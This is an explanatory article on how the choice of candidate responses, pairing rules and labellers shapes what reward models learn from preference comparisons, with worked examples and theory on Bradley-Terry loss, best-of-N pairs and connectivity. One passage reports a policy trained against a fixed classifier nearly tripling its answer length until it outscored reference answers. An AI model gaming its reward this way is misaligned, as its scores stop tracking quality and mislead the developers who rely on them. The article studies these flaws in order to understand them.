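# How the choice of candidate responses shapes what a reward model learns from preference comparisons

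## What a candidate pool is and how a reward model learns from it

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns one number, a score that should predict which responses people, or another judge, would prefer. Developers of language models use these scores in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to write responses people like. Because developers can't measure the quality of an answer directly, they train the reward model on comparisons, each of which records which of two responses to the same prompt a judge preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that comparisons are a practical form of data because people and AI judges find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one.

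The candidate pool is the set of responses to a prompt from which a developer draws the pairs to compare. The responses may come from one model, many models, or people. The choice of pool matters because a comparison gives information only about the ways its two responses differ. If no training pair compares a confident wrong answer with a hesitant right one, the labels give no direct evidence of which a judge would prefer, and the reward model will score them based on what it learned from other pairs.

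### One prompt, from candidates to a trained policy

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for testing reward models, includes a question about how Test cricket differs from one-day cricket. One of the collected answers is accurate. Another reads smoothly but describes a nonexistent "bat-smacking bonus" for sixes in Test cricket.

Suppose a developer's own model had written these two answers, among several others. The developer pairs them and shows them to a judge, who may be a paid annotator or a second language model. The judge picks the accurate answer, which becomes the chosen response, and the answer with the invented bonus becomes the rejected response. As Lambert points out, the chosen response is often only better than the alternatives shown. The judge could still have picked one if both answers had contained invented rules.

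After collecting many thousands of such judgments, the developer fits the reward model to them. The reward model is usually a copy of a fine-tuned language model with one linear layer on top that turns the network's internal representation of the text into a single score (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*). Most developers train for one pass through the data to keep the model from memorising the pairs, but eight of the eighteen best reward models that Malik and colleagues trained and listed were trained for two passes.

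The scores then have two main uses. In best-of-N selection the language model itself stays unchanged: it writes N answers to a new question, the reward model scores them, and the user receives the one with the highest score. Malik and colleagues used 16 answers per question when they tested reward models this way. Reinforcement learning does change the language model, which in this role goes by the name of policy. The policy writes answers and an optimiser adjusts it to maximise

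average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π, π₀)

where r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, KL measures how far the policy π has moved from its starting version π₀, and β sets the price of moving. Rafailov and colleagues give a reason for the penalty that bears directly on candidate pools, namely that it keeps the policy close to the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate. In both uses the reward model has to score what the policy writes now, and the pool may have contained little that resembles it.

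### The Bradley-Terry formula and its loss

Most reward models rest on a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for the analysis of paired comparisons. It gives the probability that a judge prefers response A to response B:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The logistic function σ turns any difference in score into a probability between 0 and 1. If the reward model gives the accurate cricket answer a score of 2 and the other answer a score of 1, the difference is 1 and the predicted preference for the accurate answer is 73%. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the judge's actual pick:

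loss = −ln σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

For the cricket pair the loss is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the judge had picked the answer with the invented bonus, the loss would have been about 1.31. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, mostly by widening the margin, which is the chosen response's score minus the rejected one's. The worse the model predicted a pair's label, the larger the gradient of the loss with respect to that pair's margin. The gradient's size is one minus the probability the model gave to the judge's pick, so it is 0.27 at a margin of 1, 0.05 at a margin of 3, and 0.73 at a margin of −1, where the model scores the rejected response higher. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on the theory of deep learning, describes this training as logistic regression on reward differences.

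Scores of 102 and 101 would have produced the same 73% and the same loss. Rafailov and colleagues prove more generally that predicted preferences stay the same when all the scores for a prompt shift by any amount that depends only on that prompt. A poem that scores 5 is therefore not necessarily better than a cricket answer that scores 2. Researchers fix this amount by convention. For instance, *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) requires the average score over a reference distribution to be zero.

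The same subtraction removes whatever the two responses have in common. If a score is the sum of an accuracy term and a length term, the length term cancels when two answers are equally long, so the label on that pair cannot correct it. If every pair in the data matched in length, training would leave the length term where it started.

How exact the scores must be depends on their use. Best-of-N selection requires only the correct order, and *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that any transformation that preserves the ranking also preserves the winner. In reinforcement learning, the size of the differences between scores matters too, because the training objective balances gains in score against a penalty for moving away from the starting model.

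### Where the candidates come from

The simplest way to build a pool is to sample one model several times on the same prompt. The sampling temperature controls how often the model picks less probable words. A low temperature gives nearly identical answers, while a high one gives more varied answers with more errors. In *DCRM*, a study of what makes a response pair useful for training, Huang and Goyal (2025) drew five samples per prompt from a single model for some of their datasets.

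Developers can also sample from several checkpoints, which are copies of one model saved at different stages of its training. Candidates from an early and a late checkpoint tend to be phrased similarly but differ in quality.

Using a mixture of models makes the candidates more varied. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) generated candidates with 30 open-weight models from 12 families, and randomly told each model to aim for helpfulness, truthfulness or honesty to vary the answers further. *Judging the Justification* (2026) draws its eight candidates per item from only two models, three from GPT-4o and five from Qwen3-8B. Each candidate is itself a written judgment with a verdict and a rationale.

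People also write candidates, either from scratch or by editing a model's response. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (Pan, Cai and colleagues, 2025) lists rewriting by annotators among the common techniques for building preference data. According to Huang and Goyal, some early datasets paired responses from two people.

Some pools contain responses made worse on purpose. For part of their benchmark, Malik and colleagues instructed models to slip subtle factual errors into their answers. For another part, they had a language model alter the question slightly, so that a prompt about the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945 was paired with well-written answers about the bomb's effect on post-war diplomacy. Lambert describes a milder version, in which the prompt asks for a short poem about a goldfish where every sentence starts with the letter g. The developer generates the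 chosen poem from the full prompt and the rejected poem from a prompt without the letter rule, then stores both under the full prompt.

In a filtered pool, the developer discards some candidates before any pair enters the training set. The developer may filter by correctness, for example by keeping one right and one wrong solution to a mathematics problem. Best-of-N filtering draws N candidates and makes the best one the chosen response. Pukdee and colleagues distinguish two ways to select the rejected response: pick randomly from the remaining N − 1 candidates, or take the worst of the N. When N = 2, both methods are the same as an ordinary comparison of two samples.

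### Writing, pairing and labelling

Best-of-N combines three choices that a developer can make separately: what produces the candidates, which two form a pair, and who or what labels the pair. The constructions below, from Huang and Goyal and from Melikidze and colleagues, differ in at least one of these choices.

| Construction | Who writes | Which two form the pair | Who labels |
|---|---|---|---|
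| Huang and Goyal, one source | One model, five samples | Highest and lowest score | A reward model |
| Huang and Goyal, two sources | Gemma-2-9B-IT and Mistral-7B-Instruct, one sample each | The only two available | A reward model |
| Huang and Goyal, two sources with a fixed label | The same two models | The same two responses | Nobody: Gemma's response is always the chosen one |
| Melikidze and colleagues, UltraFeedback rule | 30 models | Best of four random candidates, with one of the other three | A language model as judge |
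| Melikidze and colleagues, DeltaQwen rule | Qwen 3 models with 0.6 and 32 billion parameters | One response from each | Nobody: the larger model's response is always the chosen one |

The second and third rows use the same response pairs and differ only in their labels. The reward model marked Gemma's response as chosen in about 70% of pairs, whereas the fixed rule does so in every pair. The labels therefore differ on roughly 30% of pairs. The fixed rule produces source-labelled pairs, in which the developer assumes that one generator is better and marks its response as chosen without anyone comparing the two responses.

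Pairing rules also differ in how many responses per prompt must be judged. In the set-up of Melikidze and colleagues, random pairing needs judgments on two responses, and the rule they copied from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, needs judgments on four. Pairing the best response in the pool with the worst requires judging all 30, while the DeltaQwen rule requires no judgments. Their own method, DeltaUCB, needs two. It continually updates a reward model that estimates its own uncertainty, and sends the judge the pair whose gap in quality could plausibly be the largest.

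### On-policy and off-policy candidates

Candidates are on-policy when they come from the policy that the reward model's scores will be used to train, and off-policy when they come from anywhere else. The same public dataset can therefore be on-policy for the model that generated it and off-policy for every other model. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) counts even samples from earlier versions of the policy as off-policy. It also separates this distinction from the one between offline and online training, which concerns whether the dataset stays fixed or grows during training. According to Lambert, work on preference data uses "on-policy" more loosely to mean that the responses come from the current family of models, so responses from a recent checkpoint qualify.

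*Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) used 2,000 prompts from UltraFeedback to compare the probabilities that models assigned to their own samples and to the dataset's responses. The models' own samples had the higher probability in 84.3% to 96.5% of comparisons, depending on the model. Off-policy pairs therefore mostly compare texts that the policy is less likely to write than its own samples.

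### Held-out accuracy

Developers usually check a reward model by its held-out accuracy, the share of unseen pairs in which it gives the chosen response the higher score. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) counts a tie as half a success, so a model that gives every response the same score reaches 50%. Accuracy depends only on the sign of the margin, so scores of 2 and 1 for the cricket answers count the same as scores of 1.01 and 1.

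The test pairs normally come from the same pool as the training pairs, because the developer collects one set of comparisons and sets part of it aside for testing. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026), for example, drew a new 80/20 split of a single pool for each of 50 random seeds. An accuracy of 90% on such a split applies only to pairs from the same writers under the same pairing rule, and it can fall a good deal on pairs that differ in subtler ways. Measuring accuracy on other kinds of pairs requires separate test sets. Razin and colleagues trained on UltraFeedback and tested on its own test set, then also tested on paraphrased and translated versions of the responses and on datasets of mathematics and code.

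### Training a policy directly on the pairs

Many experiments on preference data use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, instead of fitting a separate reward model. DPO trains the policy on the labelled pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss, replacing the score r(x, y) with β · ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)), which grows as the policy becomes more likely to write y than its starting version was. The pool also limits DPO. Pan and colleagues observe that the DPO loss contains no explicit term to raise the probability of a good response that is absent from the comparisons.

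DPO results are indirect evidence about reward models. Razin and colleagues trained DPO models and reward models from the same language models, on the same pairs and with the same loss, and found that the DPO models' scores relied more on a response's exact wording. The DPO models often ranked unseen pairs less accurately, especially after paraphrase or translation, but they were about as accurate as the reward models when the subject changed to mathematics or code.

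## Theory: what the training loss recovers from a given pool

A reward model depends on its pool even when the developer can collect unlimited comparisons and train on them perfectly. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, work out what such a model would learn. They start from the labelled pairs and ask which preferences those pairs contain and which scores the loss recovers from them. Researchers analysing the Bradley-Terry model usually assume instead that every response has a true quality score, and ask how quickly training finds it.

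### Each pair counts as often as it occurs

Take two responses y and y′ to a prompt x, and let ω be the share of their comparisons in which the label favours y. Pukdee and colleagues prove that the expected Bradley-Terry loss equals

constant + Z · average over compared pairs of KL(ω ‖ σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)))

Here KL measures how far the reward model's predicted probability lies from ω, and Z is a positive number that doesn't depend on the reward model. The average weights each pair by its frequency in the data. A mismatch on a pair that makes up 5% of the comparisons therefore adds five times as much to the loss as the same mismatch on a pair that makes up 1%, and a mismatch on a pair that never occurs adds nothing.

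If some set of scores reproduces every ω, the pair frequencies don't affect the ideal result on the compared pairs, because all the KL terms can be zero at once. They matter when no such scores exist. Suppose judges prefer answer A to B 80% of the time, B to C 80% of the time, and C to A 80% of the time. No three scores can reproduce that cycle. When the three pairs are equally common, the best fit gives all three answers the same score. When A–B and B–C each make up 45% of the data and C–A only 10%, the best-fitting scores are 1.39 for A, 0.69 for B and 0 for C. The reward model then predicts that judges prefer C to A 20% of the time, when the true figure is 80%. If the developer instead makes B–C the rare pair, C gets the highest score, even though the judges' preferences haven't changed.

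*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives a general proof that if preferences don't fit the Bradley-Terry model, the best-fitting reward model changes with the distribution from which the developer samples responses. Collecting more of the same data does not correct the misfit. Pukdee and colleagues added cycles to a set of synthetic preferences in a way that left the best-fitting scores unchanged. After 131,072 comparisons, the reward models were close to those scores with or without the cycles, but their predicted probabilities were off by an average of 6.6 percentage points with the cycles and 2.8 without.

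Leaving out a pair of answers is often harmless. If one score per answer can describe the judge's preferences, comparing A with B and B with C also determines the difference in score between A and C. Missing pairs do harm when they leave out a whole kind of difference between answers.

### When the source decides the label

The theory gives its most concrete answer for source-labelled pairs. Suppose a developer draws the chosen response from a "good" generator with probabilities p₊(y | x) and, independently, the rejected response from a "bad" generator with probabilities p₋(y | x). A pair made up of y and y′ can then come about in two ways. Either the good generator wrote y and the bad one wrote y′, with probability p₊(y | x) · p₋(y′ | x), or they wrote them the other way round, with probability p₊(y′ | x) · p₋(y | x). Dividing one by the other gives the odds that the label favours y. The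 Bradley-Terry model sets the same odds to e raised to the power r(x, y) − r(x, y′), and the two agree for every pair when

r(x, y) = log [p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x)]

up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. This is the log-density-ratio result of Pukdee and colleagues. They also prove a converse: any preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model could have come from some pair of independent generators. Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026), in *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, state the same result for pairs that match an expert's answer with a sample from the policy.

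The DeltaQwen rule, which always marks the larger model's response as chosen, fits this description. A perfect reward model for those pairs would estimate how much more likely the larger model is than the smaller one to write a given text. Quality affects the score only where the two models differ in it. If both make some factual error equally often, the error leaves the ratio unchanged and is not penalized. Differences in habit affect the score just as differences in quality do. Suppose the larger model opens 50% of its answers with a stock phrase, the smaller model opens 5% of its answers with it, and the phrase is independent of the rest of the answer. Including the phrase then raises the score by ln 19, or 2.94.

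The result assumes that the two responses are drawn independently. If a developer produces the chosen response by editing the rejected one, the two are not independent, and Pukdee and colleagues warn that the Bradley-Terry model may then be the wrong model. Best-of-N pairs are not independent either, because the choice of one response restricts what the other can be. Pukdee and colleagues analyse these pairs in a companion paper.

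### A worked example with two generators

Suppose 90% of the strong generator's answers are long and 90% are correct, while 10% of the weak generator's answers are long and 30% are correct. Length and correctness are independent within each generator, and the reward model can detect both. The developer marks every answer from the strong generator as chosen.

| Answer | Probability, strong generator | Probability, weak generator | Ratio | Score (log of ratio) |
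|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long, correct | 0.81 | 0.03 | 27 | 3.30 |
| Long, wrong | 0.09 | 0.07 | 1.29 | 0.25 |
| Short, correct | 0.09 | 0.27 | 0.33 | −1.10 |
| Short, wrong | 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.016 | −4.14 |

Every long wrong answer scores 1.35 points higher than every short correct one. Being long adds more to the score (ln 81, or 4.39 points) than being correct (ln 21, or 3.04 points) because the generators differ more in length than in correctness.

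Held-out accuracy does not reveal the problem. A long correct answer from the strong generator outscores 97% of the weak generator's answers and ties with the other 3%, for an accuracy of 98.5% when ties count as half. The corresponding figures are 93.5% for long wrong answers, 76.5% for short correct ones and 31.5% for short wrong ones. Weighting these four figures by how often the strong generator writes each type gives an overall accuracy of 95.4%, compared with 90% for a rule based only on length and 80% for one based only on correctness.

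No reward model that uses only these two features can exceed 95.4% accuracy, because the log ratio orders each pair of types as most of its labels do. A reward model that ranked short correct answers above long wrong ones would score 93.6%, so a developer selecting models by held-out accuracy would reject it. The gap is small because only 3.1% of the pairs compare a long wrong answer with a short correct one. The label favours the wrong answer in 79% of those pairs.

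Real generators differ in far more than two features. *More is Less* (2025) reports that a linear classifier easily separated chosen from rejected responses when GPT-4 had written the chosen ones and the model in training had written the rejected ones. The two groups overlapped more when one model had written both and a reward model had picked between them. In *Inverse-RLignment*, Sun and van der Schaar (2024) tried to limit such cues by training their reward model to distinguish a model's outputs before and after fine-tuning on expert examples, rather than the experts' text from the model's. Wiliński and colleagues explain that this was meant to reduce the risk of the reward model scoring a response's origin instead of its quality.

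Wiliński and colleagues tested a score of this kind by training a logistic classifier to tell GPT-5.1's answers from those of a smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, using eight features that included helpfulness, harmlessness and length. The classifier scores single responses rather than pairs, but its ideal score also rises with the density ratio of those features. On unseen prompts, a random GPT-5.1 answer outscored a random GPT-OSS answer 83% of the time when the intended reader was an adult and 91% when it was a child. The researchers then used the classifier to pick the best of 16 GPT-OSS answers. A language-model judge preferred the pick to another random candidate in 54% of the untied comparisons for adults, which is statistically indistinguishable from chance, and in 63% for children. They suggest that the 16 candidates were too similar for the choice to matter much. That is plausible, but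 it also means that the classifier's success at telling two sources apart was little evidence of how well it could distinguish between answers from one source.

Training a policy against a fixed version of the classifier did more damage. The policy's average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the GPT-5.1 answers averaged 532. By the end, the policy's answers nearly always outscored GPT-5.1's. Retraining the classifier on the policy's recent answers kept the average near 648 tokens.

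### The same pool with a judge

Suppose a judge who cares only about correctness and never makes a mistake labels the pairs from the worked example. The developer drops the pairs in which both answers are right or both are wrong, which leaves 66% of them. Correctness predicts every remaining label, but length alone still predicts 86% of them, because the strong generator wrote the chosen answer in 95% of the remaining pairs and its answers are usually longer.

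| What the reward model uses | Accuracy on source labels | Accuracy on the judge's labels |
|---|---|---|
| Length only | 90.0% | 86.4% |
| Correctness only | 80.0% | 100% |
| Both, with length worth more | 95.4% | 95.4% |
| Both, with correctness worth more | 93.6% | 100% |

Judging corrects the labels, so the short correct answer now wins every comparison with a long wrong one. A reward model that fits the data perfectly therefore can't score the wrong answer higher. But the correct answer is still longer in 77% of the pairs, equally long in 18% and shorter in less than 5%. A reward model that ranks answers by length first and correctness second gets only that last group wrong, so it would have high accuracy on a held-out split.

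Which of these models a developer gets therefore depends on how training proceeds. Suppose a reward model has one weight for length and one for correctness, both starting at zero. Every pair raises the correctness weight, while the 77% raise the length weight, the 5% lower it and the rest have no effect on it. If the network represents both features equally strongly, the length weight grows 73% as fast as the correctness weight on the first step. If the numbers that encode length are twice as large, length affects the score 2.9 times as much as correctness after that step, and the model scores the long wrong answer higher than the short correct one.

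Learning to favor length early also slows the reward model's learning of correctness. Once the model scores long answers 2 points above short ones, with its correctness weight still at zero, the average gradient on that weight has fallen from 0.50 to 0.22, because the model already ranks most pairs correctly. *Gradient Starvation* (2020) describes this effect in neural-network classifiers: a feature that the network learns quickly leaves less gradient for learning the others.

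In the example, longer training eventually corrects the order. Since correctness explains every label, raising its weight always lowers the loss, so the loss has no minimum at any finite weight. Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017), in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved that gradient descent on a linear model then turns toward the direction with the largest margin on the hardest example. Here that direction puts all the weight on correctness. They also showed that the convergence is very slow. Most developers stop after one pass through the data. Even with unlimited training, the length weight settles near 1.4 while the correctness weight keeps growing. Of two correct answers, the longer one would still score higher, although the judge never rewarded length. If the developer had kept the ties and labelled them by coin flip, those pairs would have driven the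 length weight to zero.

The example is linear, and a large network may not correct itself in the same way. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) separates how well a feature predicts the label from how easily a network can extract it, which it calls availability. Its theory and experiments show that a network can rely on a more available feature over a more predictive one. This bias is inevitable in a nonlinear network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, but not in a linear network. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut's measured availability rose with its correlation with the true label. In a preference dataset, the choice of generators sets that correlation. Both papers study classifiers rather than reward models, so they support the mechanism but don't establish how strong it is in preference training.

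In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) tracked the margin of each training pair as reward models trained on three datasets. Most margins stayed near zero. When the reward model was confident, it usually preferred the longer response, whether that was right or wrong. They then removed pairs until longer and shorter responses won equally often. In a dataset labelled by StackExchange upvotes, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to −0.09, and accuracy dropped from 70% to 62%. In RLCD, where the label records whether a response came from a prompt for good or bad output, the correlation fell only from 0.67 to 0.62. The two datasets also differ in subject, so the comparison can't show that RLCD's labelling caused the correlation to persist.

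A developer can also reweight pairs during training. In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) alter each response without changing its meaning, measure how far the margin moves, and reduce the weight of pairs whose margins move a lot. They report more robust reward models. In the loss formula, this gives unusual pairs a larger share of the average, but it can't supply a contrast that the pool lacks.

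### Margin and connectivity

With a limited number of comparisons, the learned scores contain errors even if the labels are right. Two responses are still ordered correctly if the error in their learned margin, the difference between their scores, is smaller than their true margin. With an error of 1.5 points, a pair truly 2 points apart is ordered correctly, but a pair 1 point apart may not be. Pukdee and colleagues base their accuracy guarantee on this observation, so the guarantee depends on the size of the true margins and the likely size of the errors.

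The errors depend on connectivity, which they define for a training distribution P, a test distribution Q and a class H of possible reward models:

λ = smallest value, over all f and g in H, of [average over training pairs of (Δf − Δg)²] / [variance of f − g over test responses]

For two candidate reward models f and g, the numerator is their disagreement on the training pairs, and the denominator is their disagreement, prompt by prompt, on the responses that matter later. If they agree on every training pair but disagree at test time, λ is zero and no amount of training data can determine which is right. One example is a pool in which the two responses in each pair have the same length. With one prompt and a fixed list of responses, each with its own score, the definition reduces to a property of the graph linking compared responses. Connectivity is zero if this graph splits into separate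 pieces.

For the two-generator pool and a reward model that is linear in length and correctness, λ is 1.01 when the test answers are spread evenly over the four types. Pairs drawn evenly and independently from those types would give 2.00. Reward models are hardest to distinguish using this pool when one gives more weight to length and less to correctness than the other. The relative size of these weights determines whether a long wrong answer scores higher than a short correct one. The formula for λ doesn't include the labels, so a better judge can't raise it. Dropping the pairs that tie on correctness lowers λ to 0.71.

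The guarantee itself holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training pairs:

accuracy ≥ largest value, over all k > 0, of [Pr(|Δr*| ≥ k) − D · C / (k² · λ)]

Here Pr(|Δr*| ≥ k) is the share of test pairs whose true margin is at least k. C is larger for more flexible classes of reward model and smaller when there are more training pairs, and D is a constant. Accuracy is at least this share minus a penalty for estimation error, which grows as connectivity falls. A higher threshold k reduces the penalty but leaves fewer pairs above it, so the bound is evaluated at the k that gives the highest guaranteed accuracy.

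This form assumes that the class H contains the target, that all scores stay within some limit B, and that the training preferences follow the target exactly. A second version allows H to omit the target and adds error terms. The theorem doesn't cover the perfectly consistent judge above, since bounded scores cannot make a preference certain. The penalty also includes the factor 1/c, where c = σ(2B) · (1 − σ(2B)). This factor grows quickly with B, from about 9.5 at B = 1 to about 22,000 at B = 5. The bound is therefore useful for seeing which properties of a dataset help, but much less useful for predicting a reward model's accuracy.

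It also measures accuracy against r*, whatever r* is. For source-labelled pairs, r* is the log density ratio. Better connectivity would then help the reward model learn more precisely to score long wrong answers above short correct ones.

### Tests on synthetic pools

Pukdee and colleagues tested both quantities on artificial data with 16 items, each with a known target score between −1 and 1. To test margins, they kept the order of the items but spaced the scores evenly, which makes the smallest gap as large as possible. Reward models trained on the evenly spaced scores were more accurate, especially on the pairs that had originally been closest, though the advantage shrank as the number of comparisons grew.

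The connectivity experiment kept the target fixed and varied how often the rejected responses came from the top or bottom of the ranking. Negative values of a parameter α favored easy rejected responses, and positive values favored hard ones. Connectivity was about 3.3 when all items were equally likely and peaked at about 4.0 when easy ones were slightly favored. It fell to 0.03 at the easy extreme and 0.006 at the hard extreme. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. The latter result fits the definition, since λ describes the worst pair of reward models in the class and the actual target may be easier to learn.

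"Easy" and "hard" have a narrow meaning here. To keep the target the same, the researchers had to change the chosen responses along with the rejected ones. When nearly all the rejected responses came from the bottom of the ranking, so did most of the chosen ones. The experiment therefore shows the harm from using a pool that covers only one end of the quality range. It doesn't test the common case in which a developer pairs an excellent answer with a terrible one.

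A further test optimised the distribution of rejected responses to maximise connectivity. This always raised λ, but it improved accuracy only when the true margins were large. Better coverage could not compensate for very small margins.

### Four preference datasets and one test set

To test on real data, Pukdee and colleagues took 10,000 pairs from each of four public datasets. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF focus largely on safety, SHP compares Reddit comments written by people, and UltraFeedback covers general instructions. They trained a linear scoring layer on each set, using fixed text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four reward models on UltraFeedback's test set, relabeled with Skywork-Reward-V2, an existing reward model.

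| Training data | Average learned margin | Connectivity to the test set (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP had the smallest margins, yet it did better than both safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF, and its connectivity was at least four times theirs. UltraFeedback did best, with less connectivity than SHP but larger margins. Pukdee and colleagues conclude that a reward model needs both. The results fit that conclusion, but four datasets are a weak test of it, because a high value of one quantity can be used to explain good results despite a low value of the other. PKU-SafeRLHF also did no worse than HH-RLHF, despite having about a quarter of its connectivity and a slightly smaller margin.

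The measurements also differ from the quantities in the theorem. The target score is unknown for real text, so the table reports the margins that the reward models learned. Under the version of connectivity used here, identical training and test distributions should give exactly 1, but UltraFeedback measured 0.0009 against its own test set. Sampling error may explain much of the gap, since the estimate depends on the smallest eigenvalue of a very large matrix. The numbers are therefore more useful for ranking datasets than as absolute values.

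The eight-point range in accuracy also cannot be attributed to the choice of candidates alone. The four datasets differ in their prompts and labellers as well as in who wrote the responses, and UltraFeedback had an advantage because the test set came from it.

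## Theory: pairs built by picking the best of N candidates

The log-density-ratio result doesn't directly cover best-of-N pairs, because the two responses in each pair aren't independent. In their companion paper, Pukdee and colleagues solve a simpler version of the problem and then show how closely the usual procedures approximate it.

The two usual procedures, best-versus-random and best-versus-worst pairing, differ only in which of the other candidates becomes the rejected response. The analysis assumes that every response has a true quality, that no two responses tie, and that the judge never makes a mistake.

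### The target scores

In the simpler version, the developer draws the rejected response separately from the base distribution, meaning whatever generator or mixture of generators supplies the candidates. Let F(y) be the share of the base distribution that is no better than response y, and F⁻(y) the share that is strictly worse. Response y is the best of N if all N candidates are no better than y and at least one of them is y itself. The probability of this is

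P_BoN(y) = F(y)^N − F⁻(y)^N

The chosen and rejected responses are now independent, so the log-ratio result applies. The ideal score is

r(y) = log [P_BoN(y) / P_base(y)]

up to an amount that depends only on the prompt. Suppose a generator writes one of five answers, ranked from A (best) to E (worst), each with probability 20%. At N = 8, answer B is the best candidate with probability 0.8⁸ − 0.6⁸, or 0.151. Dividing by 0.2 and taking the logarithm gives a score of −0.28.

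| Answer | F | Probability of being best, N = 2 | Score, N = 2 | Probability of being best, N = 8 | Score, N = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 36% | 0.59 | 83.2% | 1.43 |
| B | 0.8 | 28% | 0.34 | 15.1% | −0.28 |
| C | 0.6 | 20% | 0.00 | 1.6% | −2.52 |
| D | 0.4 | 12% | −0.51 | 0.07% | −5.72 |
| E | 0.2 | 4% | −1.61 | 0.0003% | −11.27 |

Pukdee and colleagues prove that these scores always rank the responses as the judge would. The ideal scores for source-labelled pairs don't always do so, and in the earlier example they rank long wrong answers above short correct ones.

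True quality affects the score only through a response's rank in the pool, so a large gap in score needn't mean a large gap in quality. If each response is rare, the score is close to (N − 1) · ln F. At N = 8, an answer at the 99th percentile of the pool scores only 0.67 points above one at the 90th, while one at the 20th percentile scores 4.85 points above one at the 10th. If the rejected response is instead the worst of an independent set of N candidates, the approximation becomes (N − 1) · ln [F / (1 − F)], and the gap between the 90th and 99th percentiles grows to 16.8 points. Two reward models can therefore rank responses identically and still have different effects on a policy in reinforcement learning.

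In the two usual procedures, the better response wins every time a given pair occurs. No finite scores fit such labels exactly, so Pukdee and colleagues limit the scores. They prove that the learned margins then approach those of the simpler version as N grows. The squared error is at most a constant divided by N − 1 for best-versus-random pairs, and the error shrinks exponentially for best-versus-worst pairs. These results are least informative for small N, which Pukdee and colleagues list as an open problem.

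### Larger margins from fewer kinds of pair

Between N = 2 and N = 8, the margin between A and B grows from 0.25 to 1.71, and the margin between D and E from 1.10 to 5.54. In general, the margin between a better response y and a worse one y′ equals

N · ln [F(y) / F(y′)] + a remainder that stays bounded as N grows

Each extra candidate eventually adds about 0.22 to the margin between A and B and 0.69 to the margin between D and E. Wider margins leave room for larger errors in the learned scores, so they should help when the developer has few pairs.

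A larger N also changes which answers are paired with each other. The table shows the share of training pairs of each kind for the two usual procedures, excluding draws where both responses are the same answer.

| Pair | N = 2, either procedure | N = 8, best versus random | N = 8, best versus worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with E | 10% | 21.0% | 68.1% |
| A with B, C or D | 30% | 63.0% | 15.1% |
| E with B, C or D | 30% | 5.6% | 15.1% |
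| Two of B, C and D | 30% | 10.4% | 1.7% |

Best-versus-random pairing increasingly compares the other answers with A. Best-versus-worst pairing mostly repeats the easiest comparison in the pool, and the share of pairs that contain neighbouring answers falls from 40% to 0.26%.

Connectivity measures how much this way of choosing pairs hurts the reward model's learning. Suppose the reward model can give each of the five answers any score and the test covers all ten pairs equally. Connectivity is then 1 at N = 2. With best-versus-random pairs, it falls to 0.53 at N = 8 and levels off near 0.5, because every answer is still compared with A fairly often. With best-versus-worst pairs, it falls to 0.078 at N = 8 and 0.0014 at N = 16, because the middle answer hardly appears in the data.

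When the rejected response is drawn independently, the general theorem of Pukdee and colleagues allows connectivity to fall exponentially with N but doesn't require it. Their lower bound shrinks exponentially, but their upper bound also contains a term that doesn't shrink.

They combine the two effects in one guarantee:

accuracy ≥ largest value, over all k > 0, of [Pr(|ln F(y)/F(y′)| ≥ k + M/N) − D · C / (N² · k² · λ)]

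Here λ is connectivity, C falls as the number of training pairs grows, and D and M are constants. Raising N reduces the penalty through N² but increases it through λ. With many pairs, C is already small, so raising N does little to reduce the penalty.

The guarantee assumes a fixed limit on scores, which favours large N. In the five-answer pool, the ideal scores span 2.2 points at N = 2 and 12.7 at N = 8, so the limit must rise with N for the reward model to reach them. As it does, the factor 1/c from the previous section, which is part of C, grows from 11 to about 325,000, while N² grows only 16-fold. The support for a larger N therefore comes more from experiments than from this bound.

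### How many candidates to draw

Pukdee and colleagues first used their synthetic set-up of 16 items with known scores, drawing the rejected response independently and weighting all pairs of items equally in the test. With few training pairs, a larger N gave higher accuracy. With 8,192 or more pairs, N = 2 did at least as well as any larger N, and at 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to 10 points.

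They then sampled answers to UltraFeedback prompts from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and had Skywork-Reward-V2 pick the best and worst. The new reward model was a linear layer on a frozen copy of Llama. Skywork also labelled the test pairs, so the experiment measured how well the new model reproduced Skywork's ranking. By that standard, the training labels contained no errors.

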